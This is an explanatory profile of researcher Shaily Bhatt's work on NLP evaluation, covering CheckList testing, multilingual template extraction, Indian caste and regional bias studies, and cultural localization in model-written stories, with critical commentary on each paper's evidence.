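# Shaily Bhatt: career and research from Microsoft Research India and Google Research India to Carnegie Mellon

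## What path did Shaily Bhatt take, and what did the work at Microsoft Research India test?

Shaily Bhatt is a doctoral student at the Language Technologies Institute of Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. Bhatt works on evaluation in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies computer systems that handle human language. Evaluation means finding out whether such a system does its job, and for whom. Bhatt studied this mainly across languages in the early papers and mainly across cultures in the later ones.

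| Stage | Dates | Worked with | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| BITS Pilani, India, bachelor's degree in computer science | graduated 2021 | | |
| Microsoft Research India | one year | Sunayana Sitaram, Monojit Choudhury | testing models in many languages |
| Google Research India, pre-doctoral researcher | after Microsoft, before the doctorate | Partha Talukdar, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran | bias in the Indian context |
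| Carnegie Mellon, doctorate | since August 2023 | Fernando Diaz (adviser) | culture in machine-written text |
| Allen Institute for AI, internship | 2024 | Maria Antoniak, Tal August | writing across research fields |

Bhatt describes the Microsoft post as an internship. It produced three papers on evaluation that build on one another and read as a single project. The first tried a new testing method on a working product, in English. The second showed how little anyone knew about models outside the usual test sets, and the third tried to extend the method to other languages without much extra work.

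### What a single score hides

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or following words, which lets it classify or write text. The models in these papers, such as BERT and the related multilingual model XLM-R, also needed fine-tuning, a second round of training on labelled examples of one task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Researchers usually then test the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of items with known answers, and report the share it gets right.

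That number has two problems. Test items tend to come from the same source as the training items, so a shortcut that works in training will also work on the test. And an average doesn't show which kinds of items the model gets wrong. If 18% of the sentences in a benchmark contain a negation, a model that gets a third of those wrong and everything else right still scores 94%.

The 18% figure comes from a widely used set of film reviews. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the reviews that contain a negation. They then wrote simple sentences in which the negation comes last, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." BERT got 84.8% of those wrong.

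### CheckList

Their remedy, CheckList, borrows from software engineering, where testers check one behaviour at a time without looking inside the program. The tester draws up a grid. The rows are capabilities that the task needs, such as handling negation, names or typing errors. The columns are three kinds of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a batch of easy sentences with known answers.
- An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as the city in a complaint about an airline, and expects the model's answer to stay put.
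- A directional test adds something relevant and expects the answer to move a certain way. Adding "You are lame." should not make a tweet more positive.

Templates make this practical. A template is a sentence with slots, such as "{CITY} is beautiful", that the tester fills from word lists to produce many test sentences. A template with two slots and ten words for each gives a hundred sentences. Each cell of the grid has a failure rate, the share of its test sentences that the model gets wrong.

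Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on commercial services that classify text as positive or negative. Google's service misclassified 54.2% of sentences like "The food is not poor.", and changing a place name changed its classification in 20.8% of cases. They also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team behind a similar service. Although that service had already been through many rounds of testing and customer complaints, the team found many bugs it had not known about. In a separate trial, 18 people with NLP experience each spent two hours testing a model. Those who had the list of capabilities and the template tool found an average of 6.2 significant bugs, compared with 2.2 for those without either. Ribeiro and colleagues won the best overall paper award at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

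### Testing an offensive-content detector

The first of Bhatt's Microsoft papers put CheckList to work on an in-house product. Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*, tested a detector of offensive English text, built by fine-tuning XLM-R on 481,000 examples. On its benchmark of 10,000 items the detector had an F1 score of about 80. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are offensive, with recall, the share of offensive items that the model flags.)

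Annotators then wrote templates for each kind of offence the detector should catch. The detector missed 47.4% of the insults aimed at individuals and 22.8% of those aimed at groups. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that many of the personal names were new to the model. The failure rate rose to 46.6% with one typing error per sentence and to 59.1% with two. The detector failed less often on talk of violence (18.7%) and on unsafe requests, such as those about suicide or illegal drugs (6%).

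The annotators wrote only offensive sentences, so every failure is a missed offence, and these failure rates should be compared with the detector's recall on the benchmark. There it missed about 20% of offensive items. The failure rates for violence and unsafe requests are no higher than that, while those for personal insults and typing errors are more than twice as high.

The team then tested whether the same templates could repair the model. They added 60% of the template sentences to the training data, retrained the model, and tested it on the other 40%. Failures fell to 22.2% on personal insults and to nearly zero on most other categories. This alone was weak evidence, since the training and test sentences came from the same templates, so four more annotators independently wrote template sets. The retrained model did better on all four, but the size of the improvement varied widely. Failures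 fell from 28.2% to 5.7% on one set and from 26.4% to 18.8% on another.

The benchmark score hardly moved. Bhatt and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmark did not measure the weaknesses they had just fixed. That is plausible, but a less flattering explanation is that such sentences are rare in the kind of text the benchmark samples. The study also had no inoffensive templates, so they could not check whether the retrained model had started flagging too many inoffensive sentences with the same structure. Precision on the benchmark stayed close to 80%, which is some reassurance.

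The list of difficulties is probably the more lasting contribution. The original detector failed on 20% to 38% of sentences, depending on who wrote the templates, so a CheckList failure rate depends on the template writer as well as the model. Annotators wrote only five to seven templates an hour and found it hard to start from a blank page. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that it might be better for people to check machine-drafted templates. They also pointed out that a team building a model for many languages can rarely find a fluent template writer for each one.

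### Seven dimensions of a "universal" model

How much was at stake in those other languages is a question for the second paper, a survey. By 2021 developers were using pre-trained models as a starting point for nearly everything, as if they were universal. Bhatt, Goyal and colleagues (2021), in *On the Universality of Deep Contextual Language Models*, asked what that word would have to mean, and proposed seven dimensions on which a universal model should perform well, or at least reasonably well:

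- language: how many of the world's languages it handles, and how evenly;
- multilingualism: what people with several languages do with them, such as mixing two in one sentence or typing one in another's script;
- task: from labelling parts of speech to answering questions;
- domain: specialist fields such as medicine, law and finance;
- medium of expression: a tweet as against a formal email;
- geography and demography: regional and social dialects;
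- time period: words whose meaning shifts over the years.

The survey collects results from other people's experiments and reports no new ones. The largest models covered about 100 of the world's 7,000 or more languages. The broadest benchmark covered 40, and the largest dataset for a task that depends on meaning rather than grammar covered 15. For most of the supported languages, nobody had good evidence on whether the model worked. The evidence that did exist was uneven. Wu and Dredze had found that on recognising names, multilingual BERT did worse than an older kind of model for the 30% of languages with the least training data. Even for the 10% with the most, it did worse than a model built for that language alone.

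Researchers had done some work on language, task and domain but had paid much less attention to multilingualism, dialect and change over time. On some of these less-studied dimensions, small task-specific models beat the large ones. Bhatt and colleagues call their list a starting point. Its assessments of particular models, made in 2021, are now dated. The third paper addresses the observation that benchmarks cover far fewer languages than exist.

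### Extracting templates from translations

In *Multilingual CheckList* (2022), Karthikeyan K, Bhatt and colleagues set out to produce templates in a new language without a native speaker writing them. K and Bhatt share first authorship.

Two short cuts suggest themselves, and neither works well. One is to translate the English template word by word, which breaks down because word order and grammar differ between languages. The other is to fill the English templates and machine-translate every resulting sentence. That gives a test set, but one far too large for a person to check, and it throws away the convenience of templates. The paper's Template Extraction Algorithm starts from the second short cut and then works backwards from the translated sentences to templates:

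1. Fill an English template from its word lists.
2. Machine-translate all the sentences into the target language.
3. Merge the translations into one graph. Each distinct word is a point, and an arrow runs from one word to another if the second follows the first in at least one sentence.
4. Look for pairs of points joined by several short routes, with at most two words in between. The words along those routes are interchangeable, so they become the word list for a slot.
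5. For each sentence, list every template that could have produced it. Then pick a small set of templates that between them account for all the sentences.

Finding the smallest set in step 5 is the set cover problem, which is hard, so the program uses a greedy approximation. Trying every combination of slots would also take too long, because the number of combinations grows exponentially, so the program starts with no slots and adds the most useful ones one at a time.

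A made-up Hindi example shows why one English template may need several translated templates. When "The {THING} is good" is filled with room, food, service and book, the translations are *kamra achchha hai*, *khana achchha hai*, *seva achchhi hai* and *kitab achchhi hai*, because the Hindi adjective agrees with the noun's gender. The routes from the start of the sentence to *achchha* pass through *kamra* and *khana*, and those to *achchhi* pass through *seva* and *kitab*. This gives two slots and two templates, one for each gender, as a Hindi speaker would want.

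K and colleagues give an example where the same logic fails. From "Las Vegas is good", "Las Palmas is good", "New York is good" and "New Delhi is good", the algorithm could extract one template, "{CITY} is good", with four cities in the list. It could equally extract two, "Las {CITY1} is good" with Vegas and Palmas, and "New {CITY2} is good" with York and Delhi. Both options reproduce all four sentences. A person can see that the first is right because "Las Vegas" is one name, but the algorithm processes only strings of words, not their meanings. The graphs for the Hindi and city examples are near mirror images, even though splitting the list is correct only in the Hindi one.

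### The Hindi comparison

K and colleagues evaluated the automatically generated templates by comparing four ways of making a Hindi CheckList. Six software developers, all native Hindi speakers with some knowledge of NLP, worked on three of them. Two wrote templates from scratch, two translated the English templates by hand, and two verified and corrected the algorithm's output. The fourth method used the algorithm's output unchanged. The team used the templates from all four methods to test XLM-R, fine-tuned only on English data, on sentiment analysis (whether a text is positive or negative) and inference (whether one sentence follows from another). Times and template counts below are for sentiment analysis, and the human figures average two annotators.

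| Method | Minutes per template | Templates | Failure rate, sentiment | Failure rate, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 5.38 | 17 | 6.7% | 60.3% |
| Translated by hand | 2.07 | 44.5 | 16.5% | 53.4% |
| Automatic, then verified | 1.77 | 86 | 19.7% | 45.1% |
| Automatic, unverified | 0 | 105 | 19.3% | 48.4% |

K and colleagues recommend the third method, automatic extraction followed by human checking. The evidence for it is decent but weaker than it looks in the table. They count a higher failure rate as better because they take it to mean that the test has caught more errors. By that measure, the automatic methods do best on sentiment, but on inference the order reverses and templates written from scratch catch the most errors. Each method had only two people, so who they were could explain much of either result.

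The time saving is also less clear than it seems. Verifying took the fewest minutes per template, but the verifiers had far more templates to check. Multiplying the time per template by the number of templates gives roughly 150 minutes for each verifier on sentiment analysis and roughly 90 for each translator, starting from the same 32 English templates. The extra hour produced more variety, with about twice as many templates and more than twice as many words to put in them, which may well be worthwhile but does not save labour.

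About a third of the automatic templates needed substantial editing or removal. Some errors came from the translation system, which translated "poor" in "the service is poor" as *garib*, a word for people without money. Yet correcting the templates barely changed the failure rate, which went from 19.3% to 19.7%. K and colleagues therefore argue that a team without a native speaker can use the uncorrected templates to estimate the failure rate.

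They tested that idea further by generating sentiment templates in nine more languages and having native speakers verify those in three of the languages. Failure rates before and after verification correlated at 0.99 in French, 0.98 in Gujarati and 0.97 in Swahili. But each correlation is based on only six data points, one per capability, and the capabilities differ so much in difficulty that a high correlation is easy to get. In French, the unverified failure rates range from 11% on changes over time to 87% on fairness, so errors of a few points cannot change their order. The gaps for individual capabilities are more informative. For Gujarati vocabulary, the failure rate was 39% with the unverified templates and 29% with the verified ones. Unverified templates seem good enough to find a model's weak spots in a language, but less good for measuring how weak they are.

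Only the annotators who wrote from scratch filled their templates with Indian names, a difference that none of the metrics captured. The other three methods kept the Western names from the English word lists. K and colleagues note that a human translator or verifier could easily swap them, but nobody did in this study. A test can be in good Hindi and still describe people from outside India, and Bhatt's next project, at Google, dealt with what English-language bias tests leave out about India.

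### Where translated tests fall short

The sharpest later criticism came from Hlavnova and Ruder (2023). In *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features*, they name *Multilingual CheckList* among the approaches that "struggle with handling rich morphology", meaning languages in which words change form a great deal for gender, number, case and so on. K and colleagues had already conceded part of this. Their algorithm adds another template for each new word form, which quickly becomes unwieldy in a language like Finnish, with its 15 cases.

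In Hlavnova and Ruder's alternative, M2C, the template's slots include grammatical rules. A French template can specify that the adjective must match the gender of the name, producing "Julien est grand" but "Juliette est grande". Their more fundamental objection is that a test written first in English will miss features that English lacks. Swahili speakers, for example, count the hours from sunrise, so 11.30 in the morning is 5.30. Google's PaLM 2 model averaged 98% on M2C's general English tests but scored 69% on Swahili time. However, M2C again needs native speakers who understand the grammar of their language, an expense that K, Bhatt and their co-authors were trying to avoid.

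Sitaram's group has since moved away from translation. With partners in India and abroad, it built Samiksha, an evaluation of chatbots in Indian languages. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) describe its use in healthcare in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*. The full evaluation covers 17 models in 11 languages. Bhat, Hamna and colleagues report in *Samiksha* that native speakers wrote its prompts, about 23,000 in all, separately for each language and made 150,000 assessments of the answers. (The first author is Gayatri Bhat, not Shaily Bhatt.) One of their reasons for this approach is that many multilingual benchmarks are translated from English and can lose linguistic and cultural context.

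## What did the Google Research India study find about bias in language technology?

Most tests for social bias in NLP were designed around American concerns, especially race and gender. At Google Research India, Bhatt studied what these tests miss in India, where people also face prejudice over caste and region. In *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP*, Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022) tested language models for Indian forms of prejudice, built a dataset of Indian stereotypes and proposed a research agenda.

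Bhatt was the first author, with Sunipa Dev, Partha Talukdar, Shachi Dave and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, all of Google. They don't say who did what, but the study drew on several co-authors' earlier work. Prabhakaran had helped develop its main test and a dataset of Indian English dialect features. Dave had helped build MuRIL, one of the models they tested, and Dev had worked on measuring bias in Hindi.

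Their premise came from an earlier Google paper that Prabhakaran also co-wrote, *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised Indian communities, and concluded that Western fairness tests do not carry over to India. This is partly because a test for racial bias won't detect prejudice about caste. Addresses and names are also harder to use as clues to identity. An American address can be a good guide to race because of past segregation, but many Indian postal codes contain both slums and expensive houses. American researchers can use census data to link names to race, but no comparable source exists for Indian names.

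Bhatt and colleagues adapted the earlier paper's list of axes of disparity, the social dimensions along which groups face unequal treatment. They class caste (inherited social rank) and region (ethnic and linguistic identities tied to Indian states) as specific to India. The other four axes (gender, religion, disability, and gender identity and sexual orientation) exist everywhere but take local forms. For example, Christians are a majority in much of the West but 2.3% of Indians.

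### Changing one word

A perturbation test changes one identity cue in an input, keeps the rest fixed, and measures the size and direction of the shift in the model's output. CheckList's invariance test is similar but counts failures instead. The paper's example is "Gujarati people love food". Replacing "Gujarati" with "Kashmiri" or "Andamanese" doesn't change how positive the sentence is, so a sentiment model should give it the same score.

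Bhatt and colleagues took real sentences from Indian news and magazine articles and swapped the group names in them. They drew equal numbers of sentences for each group where they could, so that the topics journalists associate with one group would not dominate. They tested the model that the popular Hugging Face software library then used by default for sentiment analysis, a smaller version of BERT fine-tuned on English film reviews.

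| Axis | Sentences | Terms that lowered the score | Terms that raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 357 | Mizoram, Telangana | Rajasthan, Gujarat |
| Caste | 1,050 | Dalit, OBC | none named |
| Religion | 1,200 | Muslim, Hindu | Jain, Christian |

Dalits are people whom higher castes historically treated as untouchable, and OBC stands for Other Backward Classes, an official category of disadvantaged castes. *Cultural Re-contextualization of Fairness Research in Language Technologies in India* (Bhatt, Dev and colleagues, 2022), a short workshop version, adds Manipur and Andhra Pradesh to the low-scoring states. Two of the four states are in the north-east and two are in the south.

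The workshop version describes the caste and religion results as negative sentiment towards marginalised groups, and names Dalits, OBCs and Muslims. That description fits the caste results, but it leaves out that "Hindu" also lowered the score, although Hindus are about 80% of the population, and that the names of two small minorities raised it. One possible explanation is that "Hindu" and "Muslim" often appear together in reports of communal violence, but the test can only show that a model treats groups differently, not why.

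### Names and dialect

Bhatt and colleagues compared gender bias in multilingual BERT and MuRIL, a model with the same design but more training data from India. They used a metric called DisCo, for which a model fills gaps in sentences about named people. The metric counts the words that the model associates significantly more with one gender.

MuRIL looked less gender-biased than multilingual BERT on 300 American names, such as Mary and John, but more biased on 300 Indian names, such as Rahul and Pooja. MuRIL was better at recognising Indian names and had also learned more gendered associations with them. A model can hardly stereotype a name that it does not recognise as male or female, so a low bias score may only mean that the model has learned little about people with those names.

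The dialect test was less conclusive. It used 266 sentences covering 22 features of Indian English, each paired with an equivalent sentence without the feature. Using "only" for emphasis, as in "I was there yesterday only", lowered the sentiment score sharply. Starting with the topic, as in "my father, he works for a solar company", raised it. Many other features made almost no difference, and the effects had no consistent direction. These results, from about a dozen sentences per feature, show that the model was sensitive to dialect but not that it was prejudiced against Indian English.

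### The stereotype dataset

Existing stereotype datasets mostly described Western prejudices, and the main Indian source was a 1977 survey of university students in Bombay. Bhatt and colleagues therefore built their own dataset by pairing the names of regional and religious groups with words for jobs, subjects of study, behaviour, food, clothing and so on. They kept a pair only if both terms appeared together in at least one sentence of the Indian news collection, and dropped words that appeared with every group.

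Six annotators, three men and three women, then judged the pairs. Two came from the north-east, two from central India, and one each from the west and south. They judged whether society widely held the stereotype, not whether they believed it themselves. Three annotators judged each pair, and if at least two called it a stereotype, it went to a second round.

| Axis | Pairs judged | Marked by at least 1 | By at least 2 | By at least 3 |
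|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 2,556 | 473 | 86 | 15 |
| Religion | 1,296 | 604 | 229 | 52 |

All six annotators marked "Tamilian" with "mathematician" and "Marwari" with "business" as stereotypes. Five marked "Muslim" with "butcher", and three marked "Muslim" with "terrorist". But agreement was rare. If the counts follow the procedure that Bhatt and colleagues describe, 71 of the 86 region pairs that reached the second round got no further votes there. People evidently differ a great deal on which stereotypes are well known, which is a reason to ask more than six of them.

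Bhatt and colleagues next found that the stereotypes were more common than other pairs in two large text collections, Wikipedia and the Indian news collection. The more annotators had marked a pair, the more often its two words appeared in the same sentence. The traits that the Bombay students had associated most strongly with each group also appeared more often than those they had associated least, except for religion in the news collection, where a single very frequent pair reversed the result.

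The team found a similar pattern in the models. It had each model complete sentences, such as one about the work that members of a group were most likely to do, and checked the top five answers for stereotypes. The more annotators had marked a stereotype, the more often it appeared, except for a slight dip in multilingual BERT for pairs marked by at least three annotators. Stereotypes also appeared more often in MuRIL than in multilingual BERT.

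The evidence from text is suggestive but imprecise, because it only measures whether two terms appear in the same sentence. A sentence that objects to calling Muslims terrorists counts the same as one that calls them terrorists. "Jain" and "vegetarian" also occur together partly because many Jains are vegetarian. The model test is more direct because the model itself supplies the stereotype. However, all these models date from 2018 to 2021, and their scores are now of historical interest.

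### Whose values?

The research agenda has three parts. The first is to address social disparities by involving people who have experienced discrimination, collecting text from communities with little presence online, and studying people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. The second concerns technological gaps. NLP works much better in some Indian languages than in others, and reducing bias in one language might make it worse in another.

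The third part, on values and norms, is the most contentious. Bhatt and colleagues argue that any attempt to make a model fair builds in somebody's idea of fairness, and that this idea has usually been Western. They say Indian thinking about fairness is rooted in restorative justice, which aims to repair past wrongs. Their main example is the reservation system, which reserves fixed quotas of places in education and government jobs for disadvantaged groups. In the main paper, they say fairness measures should "conform to" this system, but in the workshop version they ask only that researchers consider how the two work together.

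In the study's perturbation test, any change in output when "Brahmin" is replaced with "Dalit" counts against the model. A program that allocates college places under a quota, however, is legally required to take caste into account. The two standards are compatible because scoring a sentence is a different task from allocating a place, but a developer who applied the test's standard to admissions as well would violate the quota law.

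The broader warning against "value imposition" is harder to defend as it stands. Much of the paper documents prejudice within Indian society, yet it also recommends that fairness measures not conflict with Indian values and norms. Caste hierarchy is a norm that many people uphold. *Sima AIunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 national survey in which only about 5% of marriages crossed caste lines.

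Naik and colleagues took real profiles from an Indian matrimonial website, varied the caste and income, and had five families of models rate each match for social acceptance, marital stability and cultural compatibility, from the viewpoint of a prospective spouse of a stated caste. Same-caste matches scored up to about 30% higher than others, and Dalit candidates received an extra penalty. The ratings may accurately predict how many families would react, but using them as advice helps to keep the caste hierarchy in place. A developer following a rule of respecting local norms would have little reason to change how the models rate matches.

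Bhatt and colleagues surely don't want that. Judging by their examples, the Indian values they have in mind are those of the country's anti-caste movement and its legal protections. That choice is reasonable, and Indian law has a better claim to authority over Indian users than a foreign company's preferences do. But the choice favors one Indian tradition over another, so the case for it has to rest on the wrongness of caste discrimination rather than on the tradition being Indian.

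Sambasivan and colleagues had been more direct about who decides, arguing that marginalised communities should help identify the problems and specify what fairness requires. Their interviewees described India's AI engineers as largely men from privileged castes and classes, so moving decisions from California to Bangalore would not be enough. They cite a Western face recognition system used by police in eight Indian states as an example of superficial localisation. Its developers tried to reduce bias by retraining it on photographs of film stars, who are overwhelmingly fair-skinned. Their proposal leaves open who speaks for a community when its members disagree, but it gives the people most at risk a say.

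### More voices, more groups

The 2022 dataset fell short of that standard, as the researchers acknowledged. It covers only English, and only stereotypes about region and religion. They tried to collect stereotypes about caste and gender identity but got unreliable results, possibly because the annotators knew too little about those groups' lives. Because the researchers started from pairs found in news text, the dataset also excludes stereotypes that people express only indirectly or only in speech. They warned against using it to prove that a model is free of bias.

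Dev, Dave and Prabhakaran soon returned to the problem with other colleagues in *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (Dev, Goyal and colleagues, 2023). They criticised the earlier method because annotators could only approve or reject what researchers showed them. This time, each participant wrote down five to fifteen stereotypes they knew, in their own words. The team recruited students at public universities, which must reserve places for disadvantaged groups, and this helped make the sample more varied.

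The 655 valid responses contained more than 2,000 stereotypes, including 121 about caste, 165 about religion and 327 about regions. They covered about 500 identity terms missing from earlier Indian datasets. Some participants listed stereotypes about their own group. For example, members of the Scheduled Castes, the official term for Dalit communities, wrote that people see them as poor and as beneficiaries of reservations, which are meant to remedy discrimination.

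Dev and colleagues then tested four models on inference. The sentence "The Punjabi person bought a cake" does not imply that an alcoholic person bought a cake, but a model with the stereotype may predict that it does. The models made this kind of error in 25% to 32% of cases involving caste stereotypes. Those figures probably overstate the prejudice a little, because some caste names are also ordinary words. Dev and colleagues point out that "Baniya" literally means trader.

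The sample was much larger than six people but still not representative. Over 90% of participants were aged 18 to 24, and 6% belonged to the Scheduled Castes, compared with about 17% of the population. The survey was again in English and left out the north-east, which includes two of the lowest-scoring states in the 2022 sentiment test.

A separate group at AI4Bharat, an Indian research centre, widened the coverage further. Nawale, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *FairI Tales*, tested 14 models on 85 groups: 30 regional identities, 24 castes, 19 tribes and 12 religions. Annotators from varied backgrounds collected stereotypes and sociologists reviewed them. GPT-4o then drafted scenarios, and people checked these to produce 20,000 templates. There were three tasks:

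- In the plausibility task, a model chooses which of two groups is more likely to feature in a given event, such as a theft.
- In the judgment task, it picks the person responsible in an ambiguous story about members of two groups.
- In the generation task, it gives advice to members of different groups or writes a longer text about them.

The results partly repeat those of 2022. Models tended to associate Dalits, Biharis and north-eastern people with bad events more than good ones, and did the reverse for Brahmins. Hindus and Muslims again fared worse than Jains. In plausibility scenarios about crime, models chose Dalits in nearly 70% of comparisons and Brahmins in under 35%. Across all tasks, the models matched groups to their stereotypes more than half the time, compared with 33% by chance.

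Some of this comes from forcing the models to choose. When Nawale and colleagues gave four models the option "none of the above", all four declined to choose more often. Still, people ask chatbots leading questions, and a model that guesses "the Dalit" without evidence makes a harmful error.

### Bias in the models of 2026

Developers now train chatbots to avoid obviously prejudiced answers, so a test that names the group may miss much of their prejudice. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) replaced group names with typical characteristics. For example, instead of calling someone a Brahmin, the text said that the person wears a *janeu*, a sacred thread. The text did not contain the answers to the test's questions, so the only correct reply was "unknown".

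On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means complete agreement with stereotypes, eight open-weight models (which anyone can download) averaged 0.05 when the text named the group and 0.31 when it only hinted at the group. Caste scored worst, at 0.60. An instruction to be fair and five worked examples lowered the caste score only to 0.23, but lowered the other categories to 0.04 or less in the per-category results that Vedula and colleagues highlight. The closed models did much better. Without the instruction or examples, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 on caste and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.15. Only ten people in India checked the hints used in the caste questions, but the gap between caste and the other categories is large.

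There has been less progress beyond English. *AmchiBias* (2026) tested five models, including MuRIL and multilingual BERT, in English and in Konkani, a language of Goa. All five leaned towards caste stereotypes in English, and the effect was weaker or absent in Konkani. But multilingual BERT could barely process Konkani, so a low score may just reflect a lack of knowledge, as with the American names in 2022.

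The closest successor to Bhatt's perturbation test is *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026). It had nine models suggest salaries, raises, counter-offers and freelance prices for technology workers, and changed only the stated identity of one person. The study used 87 identities, with every prompt written in both English and Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians use online. The suggested figures differed by 20.2% on average between otherwise identical prompts. The gap ranged from 8.1% for Gemini 3 Flash to 37.9% for Sarvam 105B, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 12.0% and GPT-5.4 at 19.0%. Sarvam is an Indian model, so local development again did not guarantee less bias.

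The 20.2% ignores the direction of each difference, so it doesn't show how much any group loses. A model that changes its answer erratically when the wording changes would also score badly. Nair and colleagues therefore measured how consistently each model ranked the groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, but reached only 0.34 in Hinglish and 0.27 in English. The rankings were more consistent than chance, but much of the gap probably comes from unstable answers. The rankings also differed between models. On religion, Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested higher figures for Jains and lower ones for Muslims, Christians and Sikhs, while Claude Opus 4.7 treated the religions almost alike.

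## What do language models change when a prompt names a nationality?

The Google study's perturbation test counted any change in a model's output as a fault. At Carnegie Mellon, Bhatt turned to tasks where the user may want the output to change. Someone who types "Write a children's story about honesty for an Indian kid in English" presumably expects something different from the American version. Bhatt has studied these differences with Fernando Diaz, Bhatt's doctoral adviser and a co-author of the two main papers.

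### Knowing about a culture and writing for it

Cultural competence is the ability to communicate appropriately with people of different cultures. It takes both knowledge of a culture and skill in using that knowledge. In 2024, most tests of cultural competence in language models covered only the knowledge. For example, they used questions from international values surveys or questions about table manners, gifts and food.

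*Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models* (Bhatt and Diaz, 2024) describes such tests as intrinsic evaluation, which tests what a model knows in isolation, whereas extrinsic evaluation tests what it does in a task that users give it. The distinction comes from a 1995 book by Karen Sparck Jones and Julia Galliers. An intrinsic test might ask for the names of the two houses of India's parliament. An extrinsic test would ask the model to explain legislatures to an Indian person and check whether the answer mentions the Lok Sabha and Rajya Sabha. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that Bhatt co-wrote, criticised the field's reliance on cultural trivia and argued that cultural assumptions also shape supposedly neutral tests.

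### Three tests on 193 nationalities

Bhatt and Diaz tested language models on two tasks, answering questions and writing children's stories. They took 345 question topics, from elections to inertia, from sources such as American and Indian school textbooks. Another 35 topics for the stories, such as honesty and farm animals, came from children's story websites. They combined each topic with 193 nationalities and collected five answers to every prompt from each of six models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, two versions of Gemma, two of Llama 2, and Llama 3 8B. They repeated this at a second randomness setting for every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo. In total, they collected about 370,000 stories and more than 3.6 million explanations. Developers have since replaced all six models, so the results show how models behaved in early 2024.

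Bhatt and Diaz first tested whether naming a nationality made any difference to the answers. Models give different answers even to the same prompt, so they compared the variation between nationalities with the variation among the five answers for one nationality. They measured variation by the number of word changes needed to turn one answer into another. In every model and both tasks, answers varied more between nationalities than within them, and stories varied more than explanations.

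For the second test, they looked for words that were frequent in one country's outputs and rare in the others', and read the top 15 for a selection of countries. GPT-3.5's Indian stories featured Raj, Priya, temples and peacocks, while its British stories featured Oliver, Sherwood and London. In explanations of politics, "gun" was distinctive of the American answers and "Brexit" of the British. Not every distinctive word suited its country. The Nigerian list included "simba", the word for lion in Swahili, an East African language.

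In the third test, Bhatt and Diaz checked whether countries with similar values got similar texts. For each country, they ranked the others twice, once by how similar their texts were to that country's and once by how similar their values were. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose the texts most like country A's are those for B, D and C, in that order, while the countries closest to A in values are D, C and B. The rankings agree on one pair (D comes before C) and disagree on the other two, so the correlation is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33.

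They took the values from Hofstede's cultural dimensions, which describe each of 94 countries with six numbers, and from the World Values Survey, which gave them answers from 64 countries to 249 questions. The average correlations were all close to zero, mostly positive with Hofstede's dimensions and mostly negative with the World Values Survey.

### Does cultural knowledge predict cultural performance?

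Bhatt and Diaz conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic measures of cultural competence do not correlate. They argue that even a model that reproduced every country's survey answers perfectly might not write well for people in those countries. That may well be true, but their experiment doesn't show it, because they compared the models' texts with real people's survey answers and never scored any model's cultural knowledge. A direct test would score the same models on both cultural knowledge and writing, then check whether the scores correlate. *TALES*, a later study that Bhatt co-wrote, came closer to doing that.

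It is also unclear why good stories would pass the third test. BLEU, the similarity measure, counts the word sequences that two texts share. Two countries may have nearly the same values but different languages, so the children in their stories have different names, which lowers the score even if the plot and moral are identical. Bhatt and Diaz chose word overlap because measures of meaning barely registered differences that were obvious to a reader, and often failed to recognise culturally specific words. That makes word overlap a good choice for the first test but a poor one for the third. The result also depends partly on which survey one uses, since the two surveys gave correlations with opposite signs.

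Bhatt and Diaz acknowledge two other limitations. Nationality is a crude proxy for culture, especially in a country as varied as India, and the names in the stories tended to come from each country's ethnic majority. The study also didn't ask users to judge the outputs. The prompt specifies the reader's nationality but not the story's setting, so an Indian child might be just as happy with a story that has no connection to India.

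### The same story with different names

In one pair of examples in the 2024 paper, Tommy finds an apple in an American park and Raj plays near a mango tree in an Indian village. Word counts can't show whether such stories differ in more than their nouns. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026), by Bhatt, Supriti Vijay, Jeremiah Milbauer and Diaz, investigates this question. Bhatt and Vijay contributed equally.

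They distinguish two ways of adapting a story. In templated localization, the model inserts cultural markers, such as names, places and foods, into a generic narrative. Their example reads like a CheckList template: {Mark, Biren} stops at a {coffee, tea} shop in {Chicago, Bangalore} after {baseball, cricket} practice, gets too much change and returns it. In holistic localization, culture also shapes the plot, setting, themes and values. Mark still returns five dollars, this time at a bagel shop in Pittsburgh, but Biren is now a driver in Mumbai who turns round at the end of a long night to return a passenger's bag.

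Templated localization is sometimes the right choice, such as when a publisher wants to keep a lesson intact but make it more familiar. It is more worrying as a default, because children around the world would get the same plots and values with local names.

### Removing the markers

The team added 90 topics to the original 35, drawing on the two values surveys and a theory of moral psychology. The topic "corruption", for example, came from a survey question. With 193 nationalities and five stories per prompt, each of five models generated 120,625 stories.

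To find the markers, Bhatt and colleagues scored how strongly each word *w* was associated with each nationality *c*, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c)) ] ÷ −log p(w, c)

Here p(w, c) is the probability that the word and the nationality occur together, and p(w) × p(c) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. The score is zero for a word that is no more common in one country's stories than expected by chance, and it rises as the association gets stronger.

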